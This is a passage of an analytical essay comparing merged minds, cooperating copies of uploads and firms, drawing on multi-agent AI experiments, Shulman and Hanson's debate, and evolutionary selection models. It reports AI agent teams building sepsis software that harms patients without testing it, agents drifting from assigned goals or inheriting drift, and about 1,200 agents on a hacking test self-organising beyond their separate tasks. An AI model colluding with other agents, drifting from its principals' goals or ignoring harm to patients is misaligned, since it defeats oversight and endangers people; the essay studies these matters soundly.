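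The teams chose to save more money even though it meant missing more patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore did not reliably make a safer team.

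The researchers then had an AI model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

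This is evidence about teamwork, because the agents shared neither their reasoning nor their histories. Merging would solve only part of the problem. If one agent noticed a danger and ignored it because it was someone else's job, a merged mind would at least know about it. If no agent tested the program, there would be no test results to share. A merged mind with several streams of thought might still need to put one of them in charge.

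*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is closer to the case of minds with different aims. In 77 scenarios, several people had to share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either each person had their own agent, or one agent received everyone's requests and served them all. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows give the percentage of the best possible outcome achieved, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients treated in time without leaving another patient stranded.

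| Task | Separate agents | One shared agent | Separate agents with the most effective help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared computing budget | 30 | 64 | Above the shared agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 97 |
| Clinic appointments | 70.5 | 84.3 | 95.3 |

In the computing task, most agents in teams of sixteen did nothing. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

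Merging would prevent some of the failures, because two minds with a common memory would not have unread messages. In another set of scenarios, agents placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one person had a special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had read it in time in only 47–67% of cases. When agents had to read their messages before paying, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

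The clinic results are less encouraging for merging. When the facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed, but nobody booked the patient in time. Messaging lowered the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 81.0% to 69.5%, perhaps because they could already share notes on patients. Clearer instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, helped most.

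The shared agent is only a rough stand-in for a merged mind, since it never had to combine two sets of memories or bargain over whose wishes counted. The last column is also not a fair comparison, because the team's clinic score benefited from extra instructions that the shared agent didn't get. Still, the column shows that a group of separate agents can remove much of its disadvantage with a few rules or a leader, both of which are far easier than joining minds.

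### Tests of closer links

More direct evidence comes from AI models that exchange internal states instead of text, though it needs careful controls. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the messages explained the gains from earlier links of this kind by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, even where the link had raised it by 15 points. As the control test by Fu and colleagues had suggested, most of the benefit came from the trained link rather than from the partner.

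Wu and colleagues then built a link that does depend on the message. The sending model drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the internal states the sender computed while drafting. This beat sending the same draft as text in 33 of 35 comparisons, by an average of 5.85 points. The receiver lost most of its improvement when it was given the wrong message, so the content mattered. But the text version had no comparable training, which probably explains some of the link's advantage over text.

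Most of the receiving models were also very weak. In one pairing, a small model scored 37% alone and 78% with help from a much larger one, but the larger model scored 75% alone. With stronger receivers, the link's average lead over text was only about 2 points. Chen and colleagues found that their own link also beat text when both models could see the question, with less estimated computation. For similar minds looking at the same problem, saving computation may matter more than getting better answers.

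The benefit was clearer when each model had half the evidence, as the economist and the physicist do. On one such test, the small model scored 32% alone and its large partner scored 35%. Together they scored 35% when they shared a draft as text and 42% when they were linked. But when the small model was linked to a much weaker partner, which scored 12% alone, its score fell from 32% to 22%. In Bahrami's formula, sharing the raw signal never hurts, because each partner knows exactly how reliable the other is. A merged mind would have to learn how reliable each member is on each subject, and until it did, a poorly informed member could make the whole mind worse.

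## Copies that cooperate without merging

A merged mind has to learn how reliable each of its members is. Copies of one upload start with the same abilities and aims, and need no link between their brains. The superorganism of self-sacrificing copies that Shulman describes is therefore the strongest rival to the merged mind.

### How copying raises output

People work below their best for most of the day because they get tired, bored or distracted, and they can't work while asleep. An upload could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it was most productive. Shulman suggests that whenever a short job came in, the group would start a copy from that state, let it do the job, delete it, and use the hardware for the next fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

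Suppose an ordinary upload works 8 hours a day at an average of 60% of its best, which equals 4.8 hours of peak work. One-hour copies running one after another on the same hardware would do 24 hours of peak work a day, five times as much. But if each copy had to spend its first 45 minutes reading about the job, only 6 useful hours would remain, 25% more than the ordinary upload. Shulman's solution is to save the mind again after it has done the reading, and make the remaining copies for that job from the new state. This would work well for a lawsuit with a thousand similar documents, but not for a thousand unrelated errands, since each errand would require different reading.

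The group could also improve the saved state. Thousands or millions of copies could each learn the same skill in a different way. The group would test them, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the group would have to discard many failures. Some successful methods would work only on the mind they came from, which would give its copies an advantage that other uploads couldn't reproduce.

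Repeating this process would matter more than using a huge number of copies. If the results of different methods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of average output, the best of a thousand copies would be about 16% above average, and the best of a million only about 24%. Ten rounds with a thousand copies each would more than quadruple output, but only if every round brought the same percentage gain, which is unlikely.

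Shulman would use similar tests to secure loyalty. The group would give copies psychological tests, place them in staged situations, and examine their software directly. All later copies would start with the motives of those that passed. Because experience might change those motives, each copy would agree to deletion after a limited time, and a fresh one would take its place. Such copies could protect a valuable skill without patents or courts. If an improved worker copied itself without limit, it would soon drive down its own wages, but loyal copies would limit their numbers and spend the profits on further experiments.

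### Who would accept deletion

The scheme fails if the copies resist. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape when its hour ended, and the group would have to use much of its gain to guard against escapes.

Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than strict identity. This connection can consist of direct links, such as memories and intentions, or overlapping chains of them. Someone with this view might see being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out.

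In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. But the person who steps out of a teletransporter remembers everything up to the moment of departure, whereas a deleted copy's surviving siblings lack its latest experiences, as Shulman acknowledges. If people do survive teletransportation, a copy deleted after an hour loses very little, while one deleted after five years loses friendships and plans. Short jobs would therefore be easier to staff than those that need long experience.

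Other people might accept deletion even if they thought it was death. If a soldier would die for her country, her copies might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies carried on her projects. Someone who judges actions only by their results might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good. Even an upload that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage this willingness to sacrifice. If it were about to become two copies and cared equally about both, it would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

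None of this requires a willingness to merge. A person might accept deletion but never let anyone else into their mind, or happily share every memory with a stranger but refuse to be deleted.

### Hanson's objections

In a 2011 reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that shared values help coordination less than Shulman supposed, because minds with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. For example, two friends who both want to meet will miss each other if they go to different cafés.

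Shulman's scheme avoids some of the work that Hanson expects will go into finding and correcting changes in values, because the group deletes copies on schedule whether or not they have changed. But deleting them also discards what they learned. A copy that spends a year on tax law gains knowledge that the saved state lacks, and Hanson warns that relying on brief copies of a single template could greatly reduce innovation. If the copies live long enough to specialise, their values have time to drift, and their skills may be hard to combine again. The group could let a few copies live longer, check them closely and use them to update the template, but it would still lose most of what the others learned.

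Hanson points out that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

Hanson's main alternative is ordinary property, contracts and trade. Before copying itself, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived on similar terms, since they could starve if their land produced too little. Selection would favour uploads that accepted such deals peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to a group. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and Hanson thinks applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

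This is a good reply to the argument about productivity, since a copy could sell an hour of peak work under a contract. But it is hard to deter someone who is about to stop existing from breaking a contract. Whoever controls the hardware can switch the copy off, so the contract should work for jobs done entirely on the employer's machine. Loyalty would matter more when the copy had a chance to escape or leak secrets. Hanson also grants that one intensely trained upload might supply all the workers for some range of jobs, and that these workers would coordinate a bit better because they are copies. The disagreement is partly about how much better they would coordinate.

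The case for contracts is even stronger against merged minds, which need a neural link and perhaps years of adjustment before they do any work. Drift is also a problem, because even if constant sharing stopped the members from growing apart, the whole mind could still change, and two living brains joined by implants have no saved state to return to. Hanson's point about coordination is weaker for merged minds, because merged friends would both remember which café they had chosen. His worry about relying on one template hardly applies to strangers who merge, since they bring different knowledge.

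### Instances of one AI model

Nobody has uploaded a person, but companies already run many instances of one AI model at once. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. It could run a million copies of its best engineer, or duplicate a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive could review every piece of code and answer every customer. Patel expects the staff to share the company's goals, but thinks shareholders would find it harder to control executives who know far more than they do.

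Patel, borrowing from the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that the best companies don't multiply and replace the rest because they are made of people, who can't be copied. An AI company could copy its whole staff, and its central executive would keep reabsorbing what the copies had learned, so the company Patel describes is partly a merged mind. Patel is only 25% confident that this picture is roughly right.

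Experiments with current models show that copies do not always coordinate well. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to name it. The players share a score, gaining 10 points for a right answer and losing 10 for a wrong one. The first player can give up 5 points to show the partner the animal, or can turn a light on or off for free. The players have not agreed what the light means, so the best choice is to show the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

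OpenAI's GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on conveys no information, so a partner who guesses will average zero if cats and dogs are equally common. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat and could coordinate with itself. The players had the same goal throughout, which supports Hanson's claim that shared values are not enough. But giving different models the same written principles for coordinating was enough to make them reliably choose the safe 5 points.

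The problem may also shrink as models improve. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports record results on two harder tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Its agents write their strategy as a program and refine it by playing against themselves. Similarity between models can also help. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models from one family are better at choosing the same answer without communicating, because their answers vary less.

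Small habits can determine whether copies use each other's work. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared a notepad that each took to be its own, and two of them each held half of a calculation. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Agents did so in only 1 of 50 runs when the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. The agents did not know that the others existed, so the experiment did not test loyalty, but a merged mind's shared memory could fail in the same way if one stream of thought checked it too early and never looked again.

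AI copies also lack the fixed loyalties that Shulman wants, because their goals depend partly on their instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave pairs of models 10 points a round and let them put some into a pool, which grew by 60% before the two players split it. The researchers falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. When both players were instructed to favour the common good, this made GPT-4o contribute about 2.3 points less per round. When both were instructed to be selfish, it often made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contribute more. Most of these effects shrank when the researchers reworded the instructions.

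### Shared mistakes and inherited drift

Copies that make the same mistakes, like merged minds that think alike, are equivalent to a smaller number of independent minds. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this effect in the variety of answers that teams produce. Thirty copies of a small model that debated gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics. On mathematics, copies that reviewed only their own answers were equivalent to about 6 independent agents, so debate had made the copies more alike. Teams that mixed different models escaped this limit. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two agents with different models or instructions could match 16 identical ones.

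Using different companies' models gives limited help, because the models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for averaging estimates, averaging any number of forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 would be no more accurate than averaging 1.3 independent ones. People who merged would start out as varied as human forecasters, and so much more varied than copies of one person, though merging might make them more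 alike.

A good organiser can get around some of this sameness. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The work took two weeks and just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. The instances avoided duplicating work by claiming each task in a text file. But when they reached the core of Linux, which was effectively one huge task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each instance hit different bugs.

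Current AI also offers a rough test of returning to a saved state, since anyone can replace an agent with a fresh instance. Every agent that Arike and colleagues tested in *Technical Report* (2025) drifted somewhat from its assigned goal during long tasks. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer models mostly kept to their goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure to change. But when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. This makes Hanson's trade-off harder to escape, because the obvious way to save what deleted copies have learned is to pass on their records, which may also transmit the drift.

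Some AI agents have been willing to sacrifice themselves, although nobody deliberately trained them to be. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running separately on a hacking test found a way to organise themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that some accepted "sacrifice" for the group. Ajeya Cotra, in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026), writes that agents did not free-ride and often risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn. The agents only loosely resemble Shulman's superorganisms, because they ran on more than one model and nobody had tested their loyalties beforehand.

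### Merged minds, copies and firms compared

| | Merged mind | Copies of one upload | Firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | High once joined, but hard to establish beforehand | High at first, weaker the longer copies live apart | Depends on pay, supervision and law |
| Variety of knowledge | As wide as its members', if joining does not make them think alike | One mind's knowledge, plus later training | Wide, but spread across people who must explain it |
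| Speed of formation | Months or years for living brains | Almost immediate once the template exists | Weeks to hire, often years to train |
| Loss of individuality | Members give up their separate identities | Many copies accept deletion, though the original may survive | Small, and members can leave |

Copies are faster than merged minds and trust each other more at the outset. Members of a firm give up the least, and the firm can hire almost anyone, which may be enough when the work is easy to divide. The merged mind's clearest advantage over copies is its more varied knowledge.

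Copying weakens even that advantage. Patel points out that a firm can spread the cost of training one AI over all its copies, and the same would be true of an upload. If one upload spent ten years learning both economics and physics and then made a million copies, each copy's share of the training would be about five minutes. The copies could notice connections between the two fields without a neural link or a bargain over preferences. Merging would still help when one mind couldn't learn everything needed, or when nobody could wait for the training. Even then, an economist and a physicist who were both uploads might have to merge only once, because the merged mind could be copied and the copies could work separately.

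## How selection would act on the willingness to merge

If an economist and a physicist merged as uploads, copies of the merged mind could staff a whole industry. The argument's fifth premise is that merged minds would multiply faster than separate ones in this way, and that their copies would inherit the willingness to merge. Doing better work doesn't guarantee that merged minds would spread, because many traits make people good at their jobs without becoming more common.

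### Why selection could be stronger among uploads

Sotala and Valpola compare a childless, top-earning lawyer with a minimum-wage worker who has three children. In rich countries, how many children people have depends more on how many they want than on how well they do at work. Even if the lawyer had many children, they might not share the talents or preferences that made their parent rich.

An upload, by contrast, could spend its wages on hardware for another copy, or an employer could pay it for permission to make one. The copy would need no upbringing and would start with all of the original's preferences and skills, including skills learned only last week. Hanson argues that natural selection, which now works too slowly to keep up with social change, would again strongly influence what people value.

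Lenders could speed up this selection. A new copy may have to borrow money to buy its hardware, and Hanson expects investors to seek out capable uploads who will live on very little, since they are the most likely to repay. If investors noticed that merged minds were good at repaying loans, they could finance thousands of such minds at once.

Copies are identical to the original only at the moment of copying, though. Hanson notes that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he expects the members of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from each other, even in their values. So some copies of a mind that was eager to merge might refuse.

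### Whether a 0.1% edge could win a whole profession

Sotala and Valpola imagine that the best worker in a field is 0.1% more effective than the second best and will let anyone copy it without limit. Every employer might then choose the best worker, which would give it millions of times as many copies as the second best. If merging brought even a very small advantage, minds willing to merge could take over just as completely.

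This assumes that every employer can tell which upload is best and pays the same price for either one. But the second-best upload could charge less. Suppose the best upload checks 1,000 invoices an hour for $100, and the second best checks 999 for $99.90. Employers pay 10 cents an invoice either way. If each upload's hardware costs $20 an hour, both have about $80 left over, so both can stay in business and buy copies.

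In Hanson's upload economy, that $80 would not last, because uploads content with low pay would keep copying themselves until wages fell to about the cost of the hardware. The best upload would then charge $20 an hour, or 2 cents an invoice. At that price the second best would earn $19.98 an hour, which doesn't cover its hardware. Shulman relies on the same mechanism, in which even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware when wages barely cover the cost of existing.

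Still, the second-best upload is short by only two cents an hour. With $1,000 in savings, it could keep one copy running nonstop for 50,000 hours, or more than five years. It could also make up the difference by finding hardware 0.1% cheaper, or by working for a firm whose systems it already knew. Workers differ in many ways, so an edge this small would rarely decide anything by itself.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said the wage would cover the hardware, the cost of training an upload divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. The training cost could easily matter more than a 0.1% difference in skill. If training costs $10 million, an upload with a million copies has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with a thousand copies has to recover $10,000 from each. So a large family of copies would be hard to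 displace, even by a slightly better worker. But the extra payoff implies that at least two lineages would survive in each trade, earning a little more than they need.

Merging may be at a disadvantage if separate minds become established first. Hanson suggested that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. If those uploads are separate minds, merged minds will have to compete with families of copies that have already paid for their training. Their best chance might be to recruit from those families, so that they start with training someone else has paid for.

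### How quickly the trait would spread

A more cautious assumption is that every upload makes copies in proportion to what it earns. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the standard rule for this kind of growth: a type's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its growth rate and divided by the average growth rate. If willing minds grow faster than the rest by a fraction *s* in each round of copying, the ratio of willing to unwilling minds is multiplied by 1 + *s* each time. Starting from one in a million, that ratio must grow about a million-fold before willing minds make up half the population, which takes

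ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + *s*)

rounds. The table assumes that a round takes two weeks, since Shulman mentions the possibility of an upload economy that doubles every few weeks or less.

| Edge per round | Rounds to reach half the population | Time at two weeks a round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 13,800 | about 530 years |
| 1% | about 1,390 | about 53 years |
| 10% | about 145 | about 5.6 years |
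| 100% | about 20 | about 9 months |

Minds with a 0.1% edge could take over a profession almost immediately if every employer chose the best worker, but under proportional growth they would need centuries, and the upload economy might end long before then. A 10% edge would change the population within a few years, though willing minds would be hard to notice for much of that time. After 72 rounds, about halfway, they would still be about 0.1% of the population. Growing from 1% to 99% would take them fewer than 100 rounds.

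Selection would favor merging only if merged minds did more work per unit of hardware than separate ones. Two merged brains need roughly as much hardware as two separate ones, so a merged mind that does 2.1 times the work of a single upload is only 5% ahead. One that does 1.8 times the work is 10% behind and will become rarer, even though it easily outperforms any individual.

Willingness to merge would also have trouble spreading while it is rare, because a mind that wants to merge gains nothing until it finds a partner. If one mind in a million is willing and minds meet at random, two willing minds will almost never meet. Willing minds could advertise, or merge with their own copies, but copies wouldn't bring the variety of knowledge that is merging's clearest advantage. The benefit might therefore be smallest when the trait is rare, which is when a benefit would matter most for its spread.

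### What the copies would inherit

Hanson describes evolution among uploads as asexual. Each copy takes all its traits from a single parent, so those traits spread or die out together. If the best contract lawyer happens to be unwilling to merge, every copy bought to write contracts adds another unwilling mind. Willing minds could have a 5% advantage and still lose to a lineage that was 20% better for an unrelated reason. With only a few dozen founders, luck could decide whether the most successful ones were willing to merge.

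Merging would weaken this effect because it can combine the strengths of two lineages in one mind, much as sexual reproduction combines genes. But once a merger has worked, the merged mind's owners can copy it as often as they like, and none of the copies has to merge again. Selection would favour minds descended from a good merger, whether or not those minds were willing to merge again.

Sotala and Valpola suggest that a large part of humanity could end up indifferent to preserving personal identity. That would make sense if minds had to keep merging to stay competitive. But their argument has a gap, because if one merger is enough, the merged minds' descendants might be very attached to the identity they already have.

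Merging repeatedly is also riskier than copying. Suppose merged minds have a 10% edge, but one in eleven attempts produces a mind that doesn't work. A lineage that needs a fresh merger every round loses that edge, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1, while one that copies its best result keeps it. Similarly, in biology, a less fit type can beat a fitter one if its offspring cope better with mutations. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because the winner sits on a broad, low hill of fitness rather than a narrow peak.

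Harris's model applies to AIs that design their own successors, which may be very unlike their parents, as a merged mind would be. Fitness does not have to rise over time and can even fall towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least a certain chance of starting a line of unchanged copies, the population eventually reaches the highest fitness available to it. Uploads could meet the copying condition by saving themselves before each merger, so that a failure would not end the lineage, but two living people who joined their brains could not do this.

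### Selection within groups and between them

A group of uploads that share memories or profits without fully merging can still contain free-riders. Some members might contribute time and knowledge to the group, while others hold back and use what they save to make extra copies of themselves. Groups with many contributors would grow faster than groups with few, but within each group the free-riders would multiply faster than the contributors.

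The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s, separates these two effects. Harris derives it for genetic types, but it works equally well if each type is a whole group:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*/*W*, *z*) + Σ *q* · Δ*z*

Here *z* is the share of contributors in a group, *w* is the factor by which the group grows, and *W* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with a larger share of contributors grow faster. In the sum, Δ*z* is the change in the share of contributors inside a group, and *q* is that group's share of the new population. The covariance and the sum together give Δ*Z*, the change in the overall share of contributors.

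In an example with two groups of 100 uploads, contributors make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or half of the total. The first group grows to 180 and the second to 120. If the share of contributors within each group stayed the same, there would be 144 + 24 = 168 contributors among 300 uploads, so the difference in growth between the groups would raise their overall share from 50% to 56%.

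Suppose the contributors' shares fall to 75% and 17%. The larger group makes up 60% of the new population and the smaller 40%, so the loss is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 points.

| Contributors' shares after growth | Gain between groups | Loss within groups | Contributors overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 20% | 6.0 points | 0 | 56.0% |
| 75% and 17% | 6.0 points | 4.2 points | 51.8% |
| 70% and 15% | 6.0 points | 8.0 points | 48.0% |

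In the middle row, contributors' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group where they are more common has grown more. In the last row, the loss from free-riding outweighs the gain from that growth. If both groups had the same share of contributors, the covariance would be zero, leaving no gain between groups, only the loss within them.

Full merging would remove the loss, because members that no longer existed as separate minds could not copy themselves at the expense of the others. Selection could therefore favour full merging over looser groups, unless parts of a merged mind began to multiply on their own, a problem Millidge calls "mind cancer".

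Copying a whole team would have much the same effect. In *The Age of Em*, a later book on the upload economy, Hanson predicts that uploads will usually copy whole teams at once. If an employer copies ten separate uploads only as a set, a member who holds back gets one new copy, the same as everyone else. Members may still be lazy, but the lazy ones no longer multiply faster than their teammates. So selection against free-riders is a reason to reproduce as a group, which minds can do without merging.

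A laboratory experiment shows how strong selection between groups can be. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red and green cells that were otherwise identical. An equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters picked 30 communities, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest communities, the mixture survived. But the experimenters had to discard half of the communities every two days to hold the green cells back, and a market might not select so consistently.

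### Earlier mergers in the history of life

Biologists use the term "major transition in individuality" for when organisms that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger one. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Rainey calls a transition "fraternal" if the parts are relatives, like the cells of one body, and "egalitarian" if they come from different lineages. The complex cells that make up animals and plants came from a union of two unrelated microbes.

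A superorganism of copies resembles a fraternal transition, in which relatives unite, and a merger of strangers resembles an egalitarian one, in which different lineages unite. The biological record suggests that relatives unite much more easily. Multicellular life has evolved from single cells at least two dozen times, whereas the union that produced the complex cell seems to have succeeded only once. Partners from different lineages have to start reproducing together, or one may leave descendants without the other. Software would make this step easy, because anyone who copies a merged upload copies both partners.

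Rainey thinks people are very unlikely ever to form anything like a beehive. Human societies compete, but they don't leave offspring societies that resemble them, and individuals gain too much from breaking costly rules. Rainey believes only draconian rules imposed from outside could overcome these obstacles. Uploads could produce such offspring by copying whole teams, and merging would deal with the individuals who break the rules.

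Selin Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, is more optimistic about human groups. Kesebir counts low inherited variation among the marks of a superorganism, but argues that shared culture can partly replace the close kinship of ants and bees. People cooperate most under an outside threat and less in times of peace and plenty. An economy in which any lineage could lose its hardware might make that threat constant.

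Rainey considers a union between people and AI much more feasible. It would require only a rule that every child receives an AI device containing a copy of what is on the parents' devices. Human-AI pairs would then differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on their differences, so selection could act on the pair as a unit. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey extends the idea to businesses. Firms don't ordinarily reproduce, but if an AI held a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, the firm's owners could copy the AI into a new setting and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent much more closely than a former employee's start-up resembles the old company.

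Firms that could reproduce like this would be serious rivals to merged minds, and they wouldn't need to link any brains. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human and an AI could form a single evolutionary unit without forming a single mind. Even if major transitions continue among uploads, the new individuals may be teams or companies whose members still have to talk to each other.

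Rainey points out that parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. In the origin of complex cells, for example, one of the two original microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Partners in a merged mind might likewise agree on equal bargaining weights and find that their descendants don't keep to them. If the weights can drift as copies change, the copies that spend less on whichever partner's goals are more expensive will have more money to make further copies.

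### Why separate minds might survive

Sandberg points out that most organisms are still single cells and that most animal species don't live in colonies, but joined forms of life make up a larger share when life is measured by mass. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that plants contain about four-fifths of the carbon in living things, and bacteria about an eighth. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson estimated that social insects are about 2% of insect species but more than half of all insects by weight. Joined forms of life can therefore use most of the resources without driving the others out.

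Single cells survive partly because they do things that large bodies can't, such as living inside those bodies or doubling their numbers in an hour. Separate uploads could likewise survive if work is varied enough. Suppose 30% of all work needs knowledge from several fields, and merged minds do it for 10% less than separate uploads. The other 70% is simple, and merged minds do it for 5% more because they use more hardware than the job requires. Merged minds would take over the 30% and then stop growing. Even if they bid up the price of hardware, they would pay the higher price too, so simple work would still cost them more than it costs separate uploads.

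The calculation of 145 rounds assumes that merged minds have the same edge in every job, however many merged minds there are. The edge would probably shrink as they ran out of the work that suited them best. Sandberg's point about exploitation is another reason to expect this, because outsiders who live off group minds do better when there are more of those minds to exploit.

Successful lineages may also limit their numbers to keep their prices high, as Shulman's loyal copies would. A merged mind that did this would leave work for its rivals, even if it was better than they were at every job. Hanson adds that employers can take on new workers only as fast as the workers can learn each job.

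How selection acts on the willingness to merge depends heavily on who controls copying. In a 2026 paper on AI that can evolve, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. Breeders decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce, while in an ecosystem selection arises from the environment without anyone making that choice. An open market in which uploads buy their own copies is an ecosystem. But if a few companies own the hardware and decide whom to copy, they are breeders, and they might prefer a predictable separate mind to a slightly more productive merged one.

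### Trading memories as bacteria trade genes

Merged minds might also change what selection acts on, by letting useful knowledge move from one lineage to another. Sotala and Valpola compare this to how bacteria pick up genes from other bacteria, including unrelated ones. A bacterium has no use for a strict genetic identity, because a gene from an unrelated bacterium may be what it needs to survive. Similarly, a merged mind might absorb any memory that could conceivably help it, and minds that refused outside memories to protect their identity could fall behind.

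If so, traits would no longer have to spread or die out together. A skill that first appeared in a lineage unwilling to merge could move to minds that were willing, and the first lineage would lose its advantage. An article in Stuff describes a faster version of this process for AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then look for code that provides them instead of waiting to acquire a useful gene by chance.

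But bacteria that exchange genes remain separate cells. They usually take in a small piece of DNA and leave the rest of their genome nearly unchanged, so the analogy supports trading memories much better than it supports merging. Bacteria also accept foreign DNA less freely than Sotala and Valpola's comparison suggests. Many carry enzymes that cut it up, because it often comes from viruses. A mind that absorbed every potentially useful memory would be easy to sabotage, so selection would probably favour minds that borrow selectively over minds with no boundaries.

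Borrowing memories would also give people less reason to merge, so selection might make them care less about where their memories came from without making them more willing to merge.

### When preferences compete

If merged minds ever came to differ only in their goals, as in Sotala and Valpola's most extreme future, none of them could win by knowing more, and their goals would determine which minds grew. Minds with open-ended goals should do better than those with narrow ones. For example, a mind that wants only to make as many copies of itself as possible has fewer constraints than one that also has to protect a particular landmark, so it should outcompete the other, all else being equal.

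How far ahead the replicator gets depends on what the landmark costs. Suppose both minds start with 100 units of wealth, and whatever they don't spend doubles each round. If the landmark needs 1 unit of upkeep at the start of every round, its protector will always have at least 98% as much wealth as the replicator, because the upkeep stays the same while its wealth grows. If the protector instead spends 1% of its wealth on the landmark every round, it will have half as much as the replicator after 69 rounds and a hundredth as much after about 460.

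So a mind can have a very narrow goal and be at almost no competitive disadvantage. Goals are vulnerable to selection if they take a constant share of a mind's resources, such as a wish to spend a tenth of its time on music. Hanson likewise expects selection to remove "frills" that don't add to long-term productivity, though an upload could keep any leisure that made it work better.

Hanson also gives a reason to doubt that the pure replicator would win. Uploads that made copies because they liked having them would become numerous for a while, but they would spend money on copies that earned less than they cost. In the long run they would have less wealth and fewer copies than uploads that invested patiently. Selection would favour minds that acted as if they wanted the best return on their money, whatever they planned to do with it.

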